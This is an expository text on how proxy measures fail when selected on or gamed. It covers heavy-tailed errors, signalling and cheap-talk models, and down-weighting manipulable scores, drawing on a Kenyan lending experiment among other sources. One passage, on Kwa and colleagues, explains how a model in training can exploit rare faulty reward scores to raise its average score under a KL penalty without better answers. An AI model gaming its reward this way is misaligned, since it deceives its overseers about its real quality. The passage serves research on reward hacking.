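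El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider other cases. If quality has an upper limit and the error follows an exponential distribution, stricter selection eventually stops helping but does no harm. If quality and error both have heavy tails but the error's tail is thinner, the score becomes an excellent guide to quality among the very top programmes.

A rare scoring error can eliminate the gain. Suppose the 100 programmes are as before, except that 1 programme in 1,000, good or bad, has a data error that adds thousands or even billions of points to its score. If any programme in the pool has such an error, one with an error wins, and its expected quality is just the average, 0.

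| Programmes tested | Winner's expected quality without faults | Chance of at least one fault | Winner's expected quality with faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

Testing more programmes helps at first and then hurts. A forecaster who knew about the faults would halve a score of 3 to estimate a quality of 1.5, but would estimate only average quality from a score of 3 million. Capping scores or discarding absurd ones would solve the problem here. Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can backfire when the outcome itself has heavy tails, because it would make an AI system that trades stocks, for example, ignore the largest gains and losses.

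Heavy tails can also defeat a common precaution in AI training. Developers often penalise a model based on its KL divergence, a measure of how much its outputs have changed since the start of training. But if the model begins to give an answer with a faulty score of a million once in every 10,000 times, its average score rises by 100 while nearly all its answers stay the same. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the scoring error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score this way with almost no penalty, even though its answers are almost no better.

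### When selection makes things worse than average

If the proxy's error is independent of quality, the expected quality of the selected programmes cannot be lower than the average of all programmes. A better programme needs less luck to pass any threshold, so it is at least as likely to pass as a worse one.

Quality can still fall from its peak as selection gets stricter, as it does in the table. Score and quality can even be negatively correlated among the top programmes. El-Mhamdi and Hoang explain this with power-law errors, whose average above a given minimum is a fixed multiple of that minimum. Suppose the multiple is 1.5 and the threshold is 10. Programmes of quality 0 need an error of at least 10 to pass, and those that pass score 15 on average. Programmes of quality 1 need an error of at least 9, and those that pass score 14.5 on average, which is lower than the average for the worse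 programmes.

If the error depends on quality, the selected programmes can be worse than average. Suppose the data faults occur only in chaotic programmes that keep poor records and have a quality of −1. Among 10,000 programmes, at least one fault is almost certain, so the winner's expected quality is about −1, although nobody has tried to deceive the department. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which expected quality falls without limit, even though the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality. The errors differ only in their tails, which are heaviest for the worst options, so checking their average and variance would not reveal the problem.

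Selection can fail even with thin tails if the test's error depends on quality. In another example from Kwa and colleagues, the test measures middling programmes (quality between −1 and 1) with a large normal error and all others perfectly. A middling programme can then score 6 through luck, but an excellent one can do so only if its quality is 6, which has about a one-in-a-billion chance. This makes the test worse at finding the best programmes than if it measured them with the same large error. Very high scores come almost entirely from middling programmes, so expected quality never rises above 1, however strict the selection.

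Majka and El-Mhamdi study a case in which low quality tends to go with large, heavy-tailed errors. In this case, stricter selection drives quality towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is somewhat lighter. A forecaster therefore needs to know how error and quality are related and how heavy each tail is.

### What a correlation tells a forecaster

If quality and error are normally distributed, the ordinary correlation between proxy and quality is enough to forecast the winner's expected quality. For the top scorer out of 100, it is the correlation times 2.51 standard deviations of quality. A correlation of 0.71 gives the 1.77 found above.

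Without that assumption, the correlation in ordinary data does not show how the top-scoring cases will turn out. If scoring faults exist, a department with records of 100 programmes still has a 90% chance of having seen none. It would then find a correlation of around 0.71, just as it would if there were no faults. But the top scorer among 10,000 new programmes would have a quality of 2.7 without faults and 0 with them.

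El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation algorithm shows how large the gap can be. They scored 100,000 settings of the algorithm with a measure that underestimated how much users' tastes shift towards what they have already watched. The measure had a correlation of 0.8 with users' true satisfaction, but the setting that scored highest on it achieved a satisfaction of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best setting. The simulation is deliberately simple, and they don't present it as evidence about real platforms.

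They also offer a rule of thumb for how selective a decision-maker can safely be. With a correlation of 0.9, selecting less than about the top half may be counterproductive, and with 0.99 the limit is about the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. These limits are far too strict for normally distributed errors. With those, choosing the best of 100 works well at a correlation of 0.71. Even with power-law errors, selection can be much stricter before it does harm if quality also has a heavy tail. In one of their examples, the harm appears only when selecting about 1 option in 4 million.

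Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that AI developers cannot find the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal and without it nobody can know the tails of the error. They consider harmful over-optimisation a plausible default and call for a limit on how hard developers optimise general-purpose AI. The uncertainty is real, but the theorems do not establish which kind of error is most common. The claim about the default therefore depends on a separate judgement that errors can grow in the many directions the proxy does not measure.

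The distribution of proxy scores gives a forecaster some evidence about whether the errors are heavy-tailed, since such errors would usually give the scores a heavy tail as well. Kwa and colleagues tried this on reward models, which are trained to predict people's preferences and used to score another model during training. One reward model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a chatbot looked roughly normal, and a computer search for texts with extreme scores found only small gains. Other researchers have nevertheless seen quality fall when training pushes such scores too high, which Kwa and colleagues think happens because the errors depend on quality. Scores alone can't reveal that dependence, so a forecaster has to measure the final outcome for some of the top-scoring cases.

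These results assume that chance determines each programme's error and that the distribution of errors stays the same whatever rule the department adopts. They therefore don't cover cases where people can influence the error deliberately. A principal who knows the cut-off can decide how much to coach, and a school just below it has the most to gain from a few extra points.

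## When signals from an interested party carry information

A school's score can still be a useful forecast despite deliberate coaching. If the department knows what principals want and how burdensome coaching is for them, it can sometimes work out a school's quality from an inflated score.

Economists treat such cases as games between a sender, who controls the measure, and a receiver, who forecasts from it. They look for an equilibrium, in which the receiver's forecasts match what follows each signal and no sender could gain by acting differently. A forecast made in equilibrium already allows for gaming, unlike the department's forecasts in the earlier coaching examples, which relied on data from before the coaching began.

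### Education as a costly signal

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considered an employer who can see applicants' education but learns how productive they are only some time after hiring them. In his example, some applicants have a productivity of 1 and the rest 2, and the employer pays each what it expects them to produce. An amount of education y costs a less productive applicant y in money and effort, but a more productive one only y/2. Education does not raise productivity in this example, so anyone who acquires it to get higher pay is gaming the proxy.

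Suppose the employer expects a productivity of 2 from anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 from everyone else. Applicants will then get either 1.5 units or none, because a smaller amount, or any education beyond 1.5 units, would add to their costs without raising their pay.

| Applicant's productivity | Pay minus cost with no education | Pay minus cost with 1.5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 |
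| 2 | 1 | 2 − 0.75 = 1.25 |

Only the more productive applicants get the education, so the employer forecasts everyone's productivity perfectly. The same happens with any requirement between 1 and 2 units.

If the requirement is only 0.8 units, the less productive applicants will meet it too, since 2 − 0.8 is more than 1. If the two groups are equally large, the employer will find that its educated recruits produce 1.5 on average instead of 2, and will have to lower its forecast. Spence describes this as a feedback loop in which each round of hiring gives the employer new data and changes what the next applicants do. A proxy can therefore fail when people first start to game it and become accurate again once the employer raises the requirement.

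Education can signal productivity in Spence's example because it costs less for more productive applicants. Economists call the general version of this the single-crossing condition. Kreps and Sobel (1994) write in *Signalling* that, under this condition, if one type of sender is willing to send a higher signal in return for a better response, every higher type strictly prefers to do so. In Spence's example, a raise of 0.75 for one more unit of education would attract only the more productive applicants, because the unit costs them 0.5 and costs the others 1. The name comes from a graph of signals against rewards, on which the indifference curves of two types cross only once.

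Single crossing ensures that a better type never sends a lower signal than a worse type, but both may send the same one. Suppose the two groups are equally large and the employer expects 1.5 from anyone with at least 0.4 units of education and 1 from anyone with less. Everyone then gets 0.4 units, so education does not distinguish between applicants and the requirement serves no purpose. It can still persist because the employer's forecast of 1.5 is right on average.

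Kreps and Sobel describe a test, called the intuitive criterion, that rules out this outcome. An applicant with 1 unit of education could not be from the less productive group, because someone in that group would end up with at most 2 − 1 = 1, less than the 1.1 they already get. The employer should therefore pay this applicant 2, which makes the extra education worthwhile for the more productive group. But the argument assumes that less productive applicants can count on getting 1.1, and critics object that nobody can assume this once the equilibrium itself is in doubt.

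Perfect forecasts can be expensive for applicants. If the groups were the same size and no one got any education, everyone would earn 1.5, which is more than either group ends up with when the requirement is 1.5 units of education. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 would cost the productive applicants more without improving the forecasts.

A school test could work in the same way if good schools could gain each extra point more easily than weak ones. All schools might inflate their scores, but the department could still infer each school's quality. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik (2021) note that manipulation need not lose any information under Spence's condition, but it can if people also differ in gaming ability (how far they can raise the proxy in response to a given incentive).

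### Cheap talk

Cheap talk refers to messages that nobody can check and that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed that in equilibrium, a sender whose aims differ somewhat from the receiver's in effect reports only which of several ranges contains the truth.

Suppose the head of a teaching programme knows how well it will turn out, on a scale from 0 to 1 with every value equally likely. The department wants an accurate forecast, and its loss is the square of the forecast's error. The head wants the forecast to be 0.1 above the truth, and the head's loss is the square of the forecast's distance from that point. The head is the sender of the signal, and this 0.1 is the sender's bias, b.

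Exact reports cannot be reliable here. If the department believed them, the head of a programme worth 0.5 would report 0.6. If it subtracted 0.1 from every report, the head would report 0.7. The head can always exaggerate more without penalty, so the department can never find the right amount to subtract.

The head can, however, credibly report "poor" for a programme worth less than 0.3 and "good" for one worth more. The department then forecasts the midpoint of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. The head of a programme worth exactly 0.3 would like a forecast of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, and so has no preference between the reports. Heads of worse programmes prefer 0.15 and heads of better ones prefer 0.65, so no head gains by lying.

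Without a message, the department would forecast 0.5 for every programme, with an expected squared error of 1/12, or about 0.083. With two possible messages, the expected squared error falls to (0.3³ + 0.7³)/12, or about 0.031.

Each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4b. At the boundary between two ranges, the midpoint of the two forecasts lies above the boundary by a quarter of the difference in the ranges' lengths, and this distance has to equal b for the head to be indifferent. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give the resulting formula for the length of the lowest of N ranges:

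length of lowest range = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

With a bias of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, dividing the scale into two ranges gives the lower one a length of 0.3. With three ranges, the lowest would have a negative length, so a third message is impossible. Once the bias reaches 0.25, even two ranges are impossible, because the upper one would have to be longer than the lower one by at least the whole length of the scale.

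| Bias | Most messages possible | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0.083 |

These are the best cases, but there is also always an equilibrium in which the department ignores every message and the head has no reason to choose words carefully. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in the original proof that equilibria with ranges exist, and confirmed the theorem.

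The head loses from the vagueness too. If every head added exactly 0.1 to the truth and the department subtracted it, the department would make no error and each head would lose 0.1², or 0.01. With the two vague messages, the head's expected loss is about 0.041. Before learning how the programme is going, the head would therefore promise to be exact, but has no way to make the promise binding.

Hasani Balyani and colleagues put eight large language models in the sender's position and found that their messages were much more informative than the theory predicts. They told each model the truth, its bias and how it would be scored. Unless prompted otherwise, the models typically reported the truth plus their bias, so a receiver who had learned the pattern could easily recover the truth. At a bias of 0.12, the messages carried about 4.5 times as much information as the most informative equilibrium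 allows. People in laboratory experiments also often reveal more than the theory predicts, though they reveal less as their interests diverge from the receiver's.

The experiment does not show that the models would stay informative if vague messages raised their scores. The receiver was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's messages, so a model that switched to vague messages would only have lowered its score. Some models could send vague messages when asked. When the researchers told the models how many ranges the equilibrium had, the four reasoning models stated a correct range in 20% to 99% of their messages, while the other four almost never did.

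### Managers who inflate current earnings

Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, modeled investors who forecast a company's future earnings from its current earnings. Managers can raise this year's earnings by giving up a larger amount next year, for example by spending less on looking after clients. Investors cannot see this happening because they cannot distinguish this kind of investment from ordinary running costs.

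Suppose the interest rate is 10% and managers sell 20% of their shares at the market price each year. An extra 1 million in current earnings leads investors to expect 0.3 million more in every future year, which raises the company's market value by 3 million. Bringing forward b million of earnings costs 1.1b + 0.055b² million next year, so each extra million costs more than the last.

Managers stop when one more million brings no net gain. In Stein's model this happens when

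c′(b) = (1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

Here c′(b) is the cost next year of the last million brought forward, r is the interest rate, π is the share of their stock that managers sell, and α is the effect of current earnings on expected earnings in each future year. The right-hand side equals 2.2, so b = 10. The company therefore brings forward 10 million every year and gives up 16.5 million the year after. The lost 16.5 million is worth 15 million today, so the company destroys 5 million of value each year.

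Investors correct for the manipulation. If the company reports 93.5 million, they subtract the 10 million it brought forward this year and add back the 16.5 million it lost by inflating last year's earnings, to infer that it would have earned 100 million without any manipulation. Their forecast of future earnings is as accurate as it would be if nobody inflated anything. It is right on average but still uncertain, because neither investors nor managers can tell how much of this year's earnings will last.

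No manager gains by stopping alone. Suppose one stops for a year while investors continue to assume that 10 million of inflation took place. The company reports 83.5 million, investors infer underlying earnings of 90 million, and its market value falls by 30 million. For a manager who owned all the shares, the consequences would be:

- a dividend that is 10 million lower this year
- 6 million less from selling 20% of the shares
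- a gain worth 12 million today on the other 80%, because the company does not lose 16.5 million next year

The manager ends up 4 million worse off. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, because managers would do better if none of them inflated earnings and investors believed that none did, but each manager could then gain by inflating. A teacher who hopes for tenure may face the same problem if all the other teachers make a special effort during probation.

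Accurate forecasts are no evidence that the proxy is free of gaming. In Stein's model, managers inflate earnings even though they cannot systematically fool the stock market. Economists had argued that managers in that position would not bother. The model also implies that managers inflate earnings more when investors rely more on current earnings. The problem would therefore be smaller at a biotechnology start-up, where investors can learn little from current losses about a drug not yet developed, than at a mature company.

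Stein gives one suggestive case. In 1980 the semiconductor maker Analog Devices set up a subsidiary to invest in high-technology firms. These firms' losses did not count against Analog's reported earnings until 1985, when a change in accounting rules made Analog include them. The subsidiary's investments fell from $9.7 million in 1984 to $4.5 million in 1986 and $6.1 million in 1987, while Analog's in-house research spending continued to grow. The model would predict this, but a single company could have had other reasons to invest less.

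### What makes the forecast accurate

| Model | Cost of raising the signal | What the sender wants | What the receiver has to know | Best forecast in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education (Spence) | Lower for better applicants | The highest possible pay | How productivity varies with education | Perfect |
| Cheap talk (Sobel and Crawford) | None | A forecast that is too high by b | The size of b | A range, or nothing if b is large |
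| Earnings (Stein) | Rises with the amount, equally for every manager | A higher share price without losing too much later | How much managers inflate | As good as with no inflation |

In the example, education can separate the two groups only if its cost differs between them, because it has no other connection with productivity. Earnings, by contrast, would be informative even if managers did not inflate them. When all managers inflate earnings by the same amount, investors can still tell which companies are doing better. But if some inflate by 5 million and others by 15 million, and investors do not know which, investors can subtract only the average, and their forecasts become less accurate.

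In cheap talk, the sender's message doesn't have to be true, and exaggerating further carries no penalty. The message can therefore be credible only if the sender's and receiver's interests overlap.

### When lying has a cost

Most real reports fall between free messages and costly signals. In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, Kartik (2008) gives three reasons why lying might be costly: an audit may lead to a penalty, falsifying figures takes time and money, and some people dislike lying. He adds to the cheap-talk model a cost equal to k times the squared distance between the claim and the truth.

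Suppose the head of the teaching programme still has a bias of 0.1, and k is 1. In the simplest equilibrium, the head of a programme worth 0.4 claims 0.5, and the department correctly infers 0.4. A head who told the truth would do worse, because the department would take a claim of 0.4 for an exaggeration and forecast about 0.3. The department can infer the true value of programmes worth up to about 0.86. Because claims cannot exceed 1, heads of programmes worth more than that all claim 1, and the department cannot tell them apart. The department's expected squared error is about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 when lying carries no penalty.

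Lying costs also help when the bias is too large for cheap talk to convey any information, which is the case at 0.25 and above. When the lying-cost parameter k is 0.1, reports carry some information as long as the bias is below 0.35.

Stricter penalties for misreporting can still make forecasts worse if the official measure is inaccurate. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) give the example of a job applicant whose grades and degrees don't exactly match their ability. If the applicant has to report exactly what the credentials show, the report passes on all the errors in those credentials to the employer. They therefore separate what a sender loses by lying, which means departing from what the official measure prescribes, from what a sender loses by deceiving, which means leaving the receiver with a false belief. A sender might lose by deceiving because they will have to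 work with the receiver later.

Suppose ability and the error in the credentials both have a variance of 1, and the applicant knows both exactly. If the penalties for lying and for deception each have a weight of 1 in the model, applicants exaggerate by 0.6 on average and the employer's expected squared error is about 0.28. If the weight on lying falls to 0.1, applicants exaggerate by 9.1 on average, but the employer's expected squared error falls to about 0.01. The employer can subtract the average exaggeration because it is predictable, and applicants now pass on much less of the error in their credentials. However, exaggerating this much carries a large penalty for applicants, and some might prefer not to apply.

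The result depends on applicants' claims having no upper limit. In Kartik's model, where the scale ends at 1, most applicants claim the maximum when the penalty for lying is very small, and the vagueness of cheap talk returns. A forecaster who reads percentages or marks out of ten therefore has more reason to worry about weak penalties than one who reads a measure with no upper limit.

### Progress reports and demonstrations

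A supplier's claim that new software is "80% finished" is usually cheap talk. The supplier can make it just as easily whether the project is going well or badly, and the customer may never be able to check what "80%" meant. The report can still be useful if the supplier wants almost the same decision as the customer, but a supplier who will lose the contract after any bad news has a large bias.

The report becomes more credible if the customer can later check it against records and charge a penalty for false statements. "The software processed 10,000 of last month's orders without an error" is easier to check than "80% finished", so a penalty for lying is easier to enforce.

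A demonstration is a costly signal in Spence's sense only if it is harder to give when the product is bad. Suppose the contract is worth 100,000 to the supplier. Running the software on data that the customer chooses might cost 20,000 if it works, and 120,000 if engineers have to fix or fake it first. Only a supplier with working software will agree to the trial. If the supplier may choose the data and rehearse, faking it might cost only 60,000, and suppliers with bad software will give the demonstration too. If the event costs every supplier the same, spending more on it does not help. Kreps and Sobel's example of a used-car warranty is a costly signal in this sense, because the owner of a bad car expects to pay for more repairs.

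Customers can sometimes also learn from a supplier's silence. Kartik discusses models in which senders can withhold results but cannot falsify them. In such a model, suppliers with the best test results publish them, so customers lower their expectations of the rest. The best of the remaining suppliers then gain by publishing, and this continues until only those with the worst results have nothing to gain. This requires that every supplier can prove its result and that the penalty for inventing one is heavy enough to deter everyone.

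## How much weight to give a proxy that people can inflate

Investors in Stein's model can correct for inflated earnings because every manager inflates them by the same amount. But schools usually differ in how well they can coach pupils for a test, so an education department can't tell how much of any one school's score comes from coaching. It can still forecast better by giving the score less weight, since schools coach less when each extra point brings a smaller reward. The best weight is usually lower than the one a statistician would estimate from the scores.

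### Equal and unequal gaming ability

Frankel and Kartik model a decision-maker who announces in advance how a forecast will depend on a measure. Suppose the department gives each school a rating, and schools want high ratings because money follows them. The rating is βx plus a constant, where x is the school's test score and β is the weight on it. The score is

x = η + mβγ

Here η is the score the school would get without coaching. The department wants the rating to match η, so the score would be a perfect proxy if there were no gaming. The school's gaming ability is γ, and m is how easily schools in general can manipulate the test.

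The term mβγ comes from weighing the cost of coaching against the reward. If adding b points costs a school b²/(2mγ), the last point costs b/(mγ). Each point raises the rating by β, so the school stops when b/(mγ) = β, or b = mβγ. With m = 1 and a weight β of 0.5, a school with a gaming ability γ of 1 adds 0.5 points, and one with a gaming ability of 3 adds 1.5.

If every school had a gaming ability of 1, the department could subtract 0.5 from each score to find that school's η exactly. It could make the same kind of correction at any other weight.

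Suppose half the schools have a gaming ability of 1 and half have 3. A score of 5.5 could come from a school with an η of 5 that added 0.5, or one with an η of 4 that added 1.5. Subtracting the average inflation of 1 point gives an estimate of 4.5, which is 0.5 too low for the first school and 0.5 too high for the second. Raising the weight to 1 would double these errors, because the schools would then add 1 and 3 points.

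### The best weight

Suppose η and γ each have a variance of 1 across schools, are uncorrelated, and m is 1. The department sets the constant so that ratings are right on average. If η and γ now stand for a school's distance from the average, the error in its rating is β²γ − (1 − β)η. The expected squared error is therefore

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from responding too little to real differences between schools. The second is the error from coaching. It rises steeply with the weight because a higher weight makes schools coach more and makes the rating more sensitive to each point they add.

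A department that looked only at scores from before it began rating schools would choose a weight of 1, because back then each extra point reflected a full extra point of η. Once schools respond, the expected squared error with that weight is 1. Giving every school the same rating would produce the same error, so a weight of 1 is no better than ignoring the scores.

The department could then collect new scores and estimate the weight again. When schools respond to a weight of β, coaching adds β² to the variance of scores, and the weight that best fits the new data is 1/(1 + β²). If the department starts with a weight of 1, its next estimates are 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65. They settle at about 0.68, where estimating again no longer changes the weight and the error is about 0.318.

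A weight of about 0.59 reduces the error further, to about 0.289. If the department lowers the weight from 0.682 to 0.67, it makes slightly worse use of the scores it receives, which adds about 0.0006 to the error. But schools also coach less, so the scores are more informative about η, which reduces the error by about 0.008. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best weight is always lower than any positive weight at which re-estimation settles.

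The same formulas give the results for tests that are easier or harder to manipulate:

| Manipulability (m) | Error at the naive weight of 1 | Weight after re-estimation | Error | Best weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.152 | 0.77 | 0.141 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.318 | 0.59 | 0.289 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.42 | 0.461 |

Ignoring the scores gives an error of 1 in every row, so at m = 2 the naive rule's error is four times as large as with no test. Re-estimation achieves most of the possible improvement, and using the best weight instead removes another 8% to 9% of the remaining error. If quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least about 79% of the weight that re-estimation reaches.

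These results can change a lot if quality is correlated with the tendency to inflate the proxy. Schools with well-prepared pupils may also have more money for test coaching. Gaming then does less damage, because the schools that add the most points tend to be the better ones. On a shopping website, by contrast, sellers who buy fake reviews may also sell lower-quality products. In the most extreme case of this kind that Frankel and Kartik consider, re-estimation is hardly better for the decision-maker than ignoring the data, while the best weight gives almost perfect forecasts.

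### The temptation to raise the weight

The lower weight works only if schools believe that the department will keep to it. Once schools have responded to a weight of 0.59, their scores contain less coaching, and a regression on those scores would give a weight of 0.74. Switching to 0.74 at that point would reduce the error from 0.289 to 0.258. A new statistician in the department would therefore think the announced rule was a mistake that made too little use of good data.

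If schools expect the switch, they will coach as though the weight were 0.74 from the start, and the error will be about 0.37. If the department then kept re-estimating, it would return to a weight of 0.68 and an error of 0.318. The department therefore has to commit to a rule in advance, even though it will later have good reason to break it.

One possible solution is to withhold the detailed data from the decision-maker. Frankel and Kartik cite a model by the economist Ian Ball in which an intermediary combines several measures into a single score and passes on only that score. The intermediary shares the decision-maker's aims and can commit to a formula, but the decision-maker can use the score in any way.

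### A field experiment in Kenya

To choose the best weight, a decision-maker has to know how easily people can change each measure and how much that ease varies from person to person. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured both in a field experiment with 1,557 adult smartphone owners in Kenya. The participants installed an app that recorded over 1,000 indicators of phone use, including calls, texts and battery use.

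The app imitated those that lenders in Kenya use to decide who gets a loan. Some borrowers game these apps. Bloomberg reported that one scam artist spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's rules, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to characteristics the app predicted, such as income or intelligence. They already had the true values from a survey and a reasoning test. Making more calls in a given week could not change those values, so any change in behaviour that raised the payment was gaming.

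The experiment had three stages:

1. In control weeks, payments did not depend on phone use. These weeks showed how people normally used their phones and how this related to their characteristics.
2. In other weeks, each participant received a randomly chosen payment for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers used the responses to estimate how costly each behaviour was to change.
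3. In the final weeks, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app guessed, for example, that they had a high income. The researchers randomly varied the prediction rule and whether participants could see it.

Texts were much easier to manipulate than calls. The estimates imply that paying one cent per text would lead a typical person to send almost 30 more texts a week, while paying one cent per outgoing call would add only about two calls. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it about twice as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

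The behaviours that were easiest to change on average were also the ones in which people's responses varied most. In Frankel and Kartik's model this variation is what destroys information, so a good rule should reduce the weight on texts more than the weight on calls. The rule that Björkegren and colleagues designed to withstand gaming did this. For income, it compares with a standard regression rule as follows:

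| Behaviour | Standard rule (cents) | Robust rule (cents) |
|---|---|---|
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | 0 |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | 0 | −0.12 |

When participants could see the rule, the robust version's typical error was 11% lower on average across eight characteristics ($4.13 compared with $4.64). An earlier version of the paper, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reported an average advantage of 13% across three characteristics. In the 2025 version, the advantage for income alone was 5%, which could easily be due to chance.

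Both rules forecast poorly. Phone use in the control weeks explained only about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence, and the typical error in the final stage was larger than the average payment. The robust rule's advantage might be larger or smaller with a better proxy, which would have more information to lose.

Many lenders try to prevent gaming by keeping their rules secret, and secrecy helped in the experiment. When participants knew only which characteristic the app was trying to predict, 61% of the estimated changes in their behaviour were in the direction that lowered their pay. Once they could see the formula and try it out in a calculator, 75% of the changes were in the direction that raised it. Revealing the standard rule increased its typical error by 23%. The robust rule, when revealed, had a typical error 9% above that of the secret standard rule, so a lender that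 has to explain its decisions would lose much less accuracy by using the robust rule.

Re-estimation can fail badly when a rule uses several measures. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a rule with three measures. The most predictive measure was also the easiest to manipulate, and half the people could game the measures ten times as easily as the rest. The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 in the original data and about 4,200 once people responded to it. Re-estimating the rule reduced the error to about 1,500, but the next round brought it back to 4,200. After a thousand rounds, the weight on the most easily manipulated measure was still alternating between high and low, because each new version was fitted to behaviour that changed once people responded to it. The robust rule had an error of about 7, compared with about 10 for predicting the average for everyone.

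Few lenders could run a three-stage experiment before launching an app. As a cheaper alternative, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) asked 171 people, including academics and online survey workers, to guess how Kenyans would respond to payments for different behaviours. The guesses had a correlation of only 0.30 with the costs measured in the experiment. Yet the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* shows that an income rule based on the guesses would achieve about four fifths of the robust rule's predicted improvement. For a rule predicting intelligence, the guesses brought no improvement, but even the measured costs brought very little.

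### When a less gameable measure increases gaming

Instead of reducing the weight on a test, a department could replace some of the questions that coaching helps with most. But Gans and Kominers (2026), in *Paying for Quality vs. Paying for Rank*, find that a partial improvement like this can increase gaming in markets where the measure sets a price, such as a wage or an interest rate, if gaming accounts for most of the variation in the measure. After the improvement, each act of gaming raises the measure less, but employers or lenders also trust the measure more and reward each point more, and at first this second effect is stronger.

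A calculation simpler than their model shows how this works. Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1 across applicants, and differences in gaming add variation with a standard deviation of s to their scores. One unit of gaming effort raises a score by s points, so a lower s means a less gameable test. Employers pay 1/(1 + s²) for each point, because that is the share of the variance in scores that comes from quality. One unit of gaming effort therefore earns s/(1 + s²).

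| Effect of gaming on scores (s) | Pay per point | Pay for one unit of gaming | Standard deviations gained in a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Reducing s from 3 to 1 raises the reward for gaming from 0.30 to 0.50. Further improvements lower the reward, but s has to fall below a third before the reward drops below its original 0.30.

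Gans and Kominers find that this cannot happen when the measure decides who gets a fixed number of places, as when a college admits the 500 applicants with the highest scores. The college fills 500 places however much it trusts the test, so greater trust does not raise the reward. An applicant gains only by moving up relative to the others, and the last column shows that one unit of gaming moves an applicant up less as the test improves. On average, gaming therefore falls whenever the measure improves.

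Gans and Kominers find that gaming can help match the best applicants to the best places, and that a perfect measure may not produce the best match. Both results depend on how the value of the places changes from one rank to the next.

Deliberately underweighting a score reduces the reward for inflating it when the score sets a price, but not when the score only ranks applicants for a fixed number of places. A lender can make its interest rates less sensitive to a credit score, so that borrowers gain less by inflating it. But if a college admits the top 500 applicants by a single test score, multiplying every score by 0.59 leaves their order unchanged. To reduce the reward for coaching, the college would have to count something else as well or fill some places by lottery.

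### Competitors, useful effort and cut-offs

A single bank has little reason to underweight credit scores. Borrowers will keep inflating their scores because other banks reward it, so the bank would use its data less well without getting better data in return. Frankel and Kartik therefore expect competing banks to end up at the weight that re-estimation reaches. They suggest that admissions likewise become less accurate as colleges compete more. A government rule or an agreement among colleges to limit the weight on test scores could help. The problem is smaller for a large search engine, because many websites adjust their pages specifically to its rankings.

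The model also treats gaming as useless effort, which is often too pessimistic. Pupils who study for a test may learn something, and the ability to prepare for a test may help them at university. Frankel and Kartik consider a decision-maker who wants to predict a mixture of η and gaming ability. If the two are uncorrelated and m is 1, then once gaming ability makes up more than about 38% of the mixture, the best weight is higher than the one re-estimation reaches. A higher weight makes scores depend more on gaming ability, so they predict it better.

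A decision-maker who values the extra effort for its own sake may also want a higher weight. A school district might, for example, when probationary teachers work harder to win tenure, as under New York City's tenure reform. If the effort is wasted and the decision-maker cares about that, the best weight is lower than the one that gives the most accurate forecasts.

Frankel and Kartik study only linear rules, in which each extra point always has the same effect on the rating. The Kenyan rules were also linear, apart from a minimum and a maximum payment. Many real decisions instead have a cut-off, such as a score below which a bank refuses a loan. Someone just below the cut-off has a strong reason to inflate their score, while someone far above it has none, so no single weight describes the incentive. Frankel and Kartik prove a version of their result for a simple case in which scores have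 an upper limit and the best candidates all reach it, but they leave more general nonlinear rules to future research.

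## Randomised trials that measured both the proxy and the outcome

Researchers can test a proxy on an old trial by forecasting its known final outcomes from the early measures alone, then comparing the forecasts with what happened. These forecasts have been accurate for some programmes and inaccurate for others, and in one trial of heart drugs the effect on the proxy was in the opposite direction to the effect on the final outcome. In almost all of these trials, though, the participants had nothing to gain from raising the proxy.

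### The California job-training test

In the late 1980s, researchers in California randomly assigned welfare recipients to a job-assistance programme, Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), or to a control group. Athey and colleagues used this trial to test the surrogate index, which predicts a final outcome from several early measures. In Riverside County, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in the control group. Over the next nine years, the programme raised the share of people in work by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 1.2 points. It raised average earnings by $249 a quarter.

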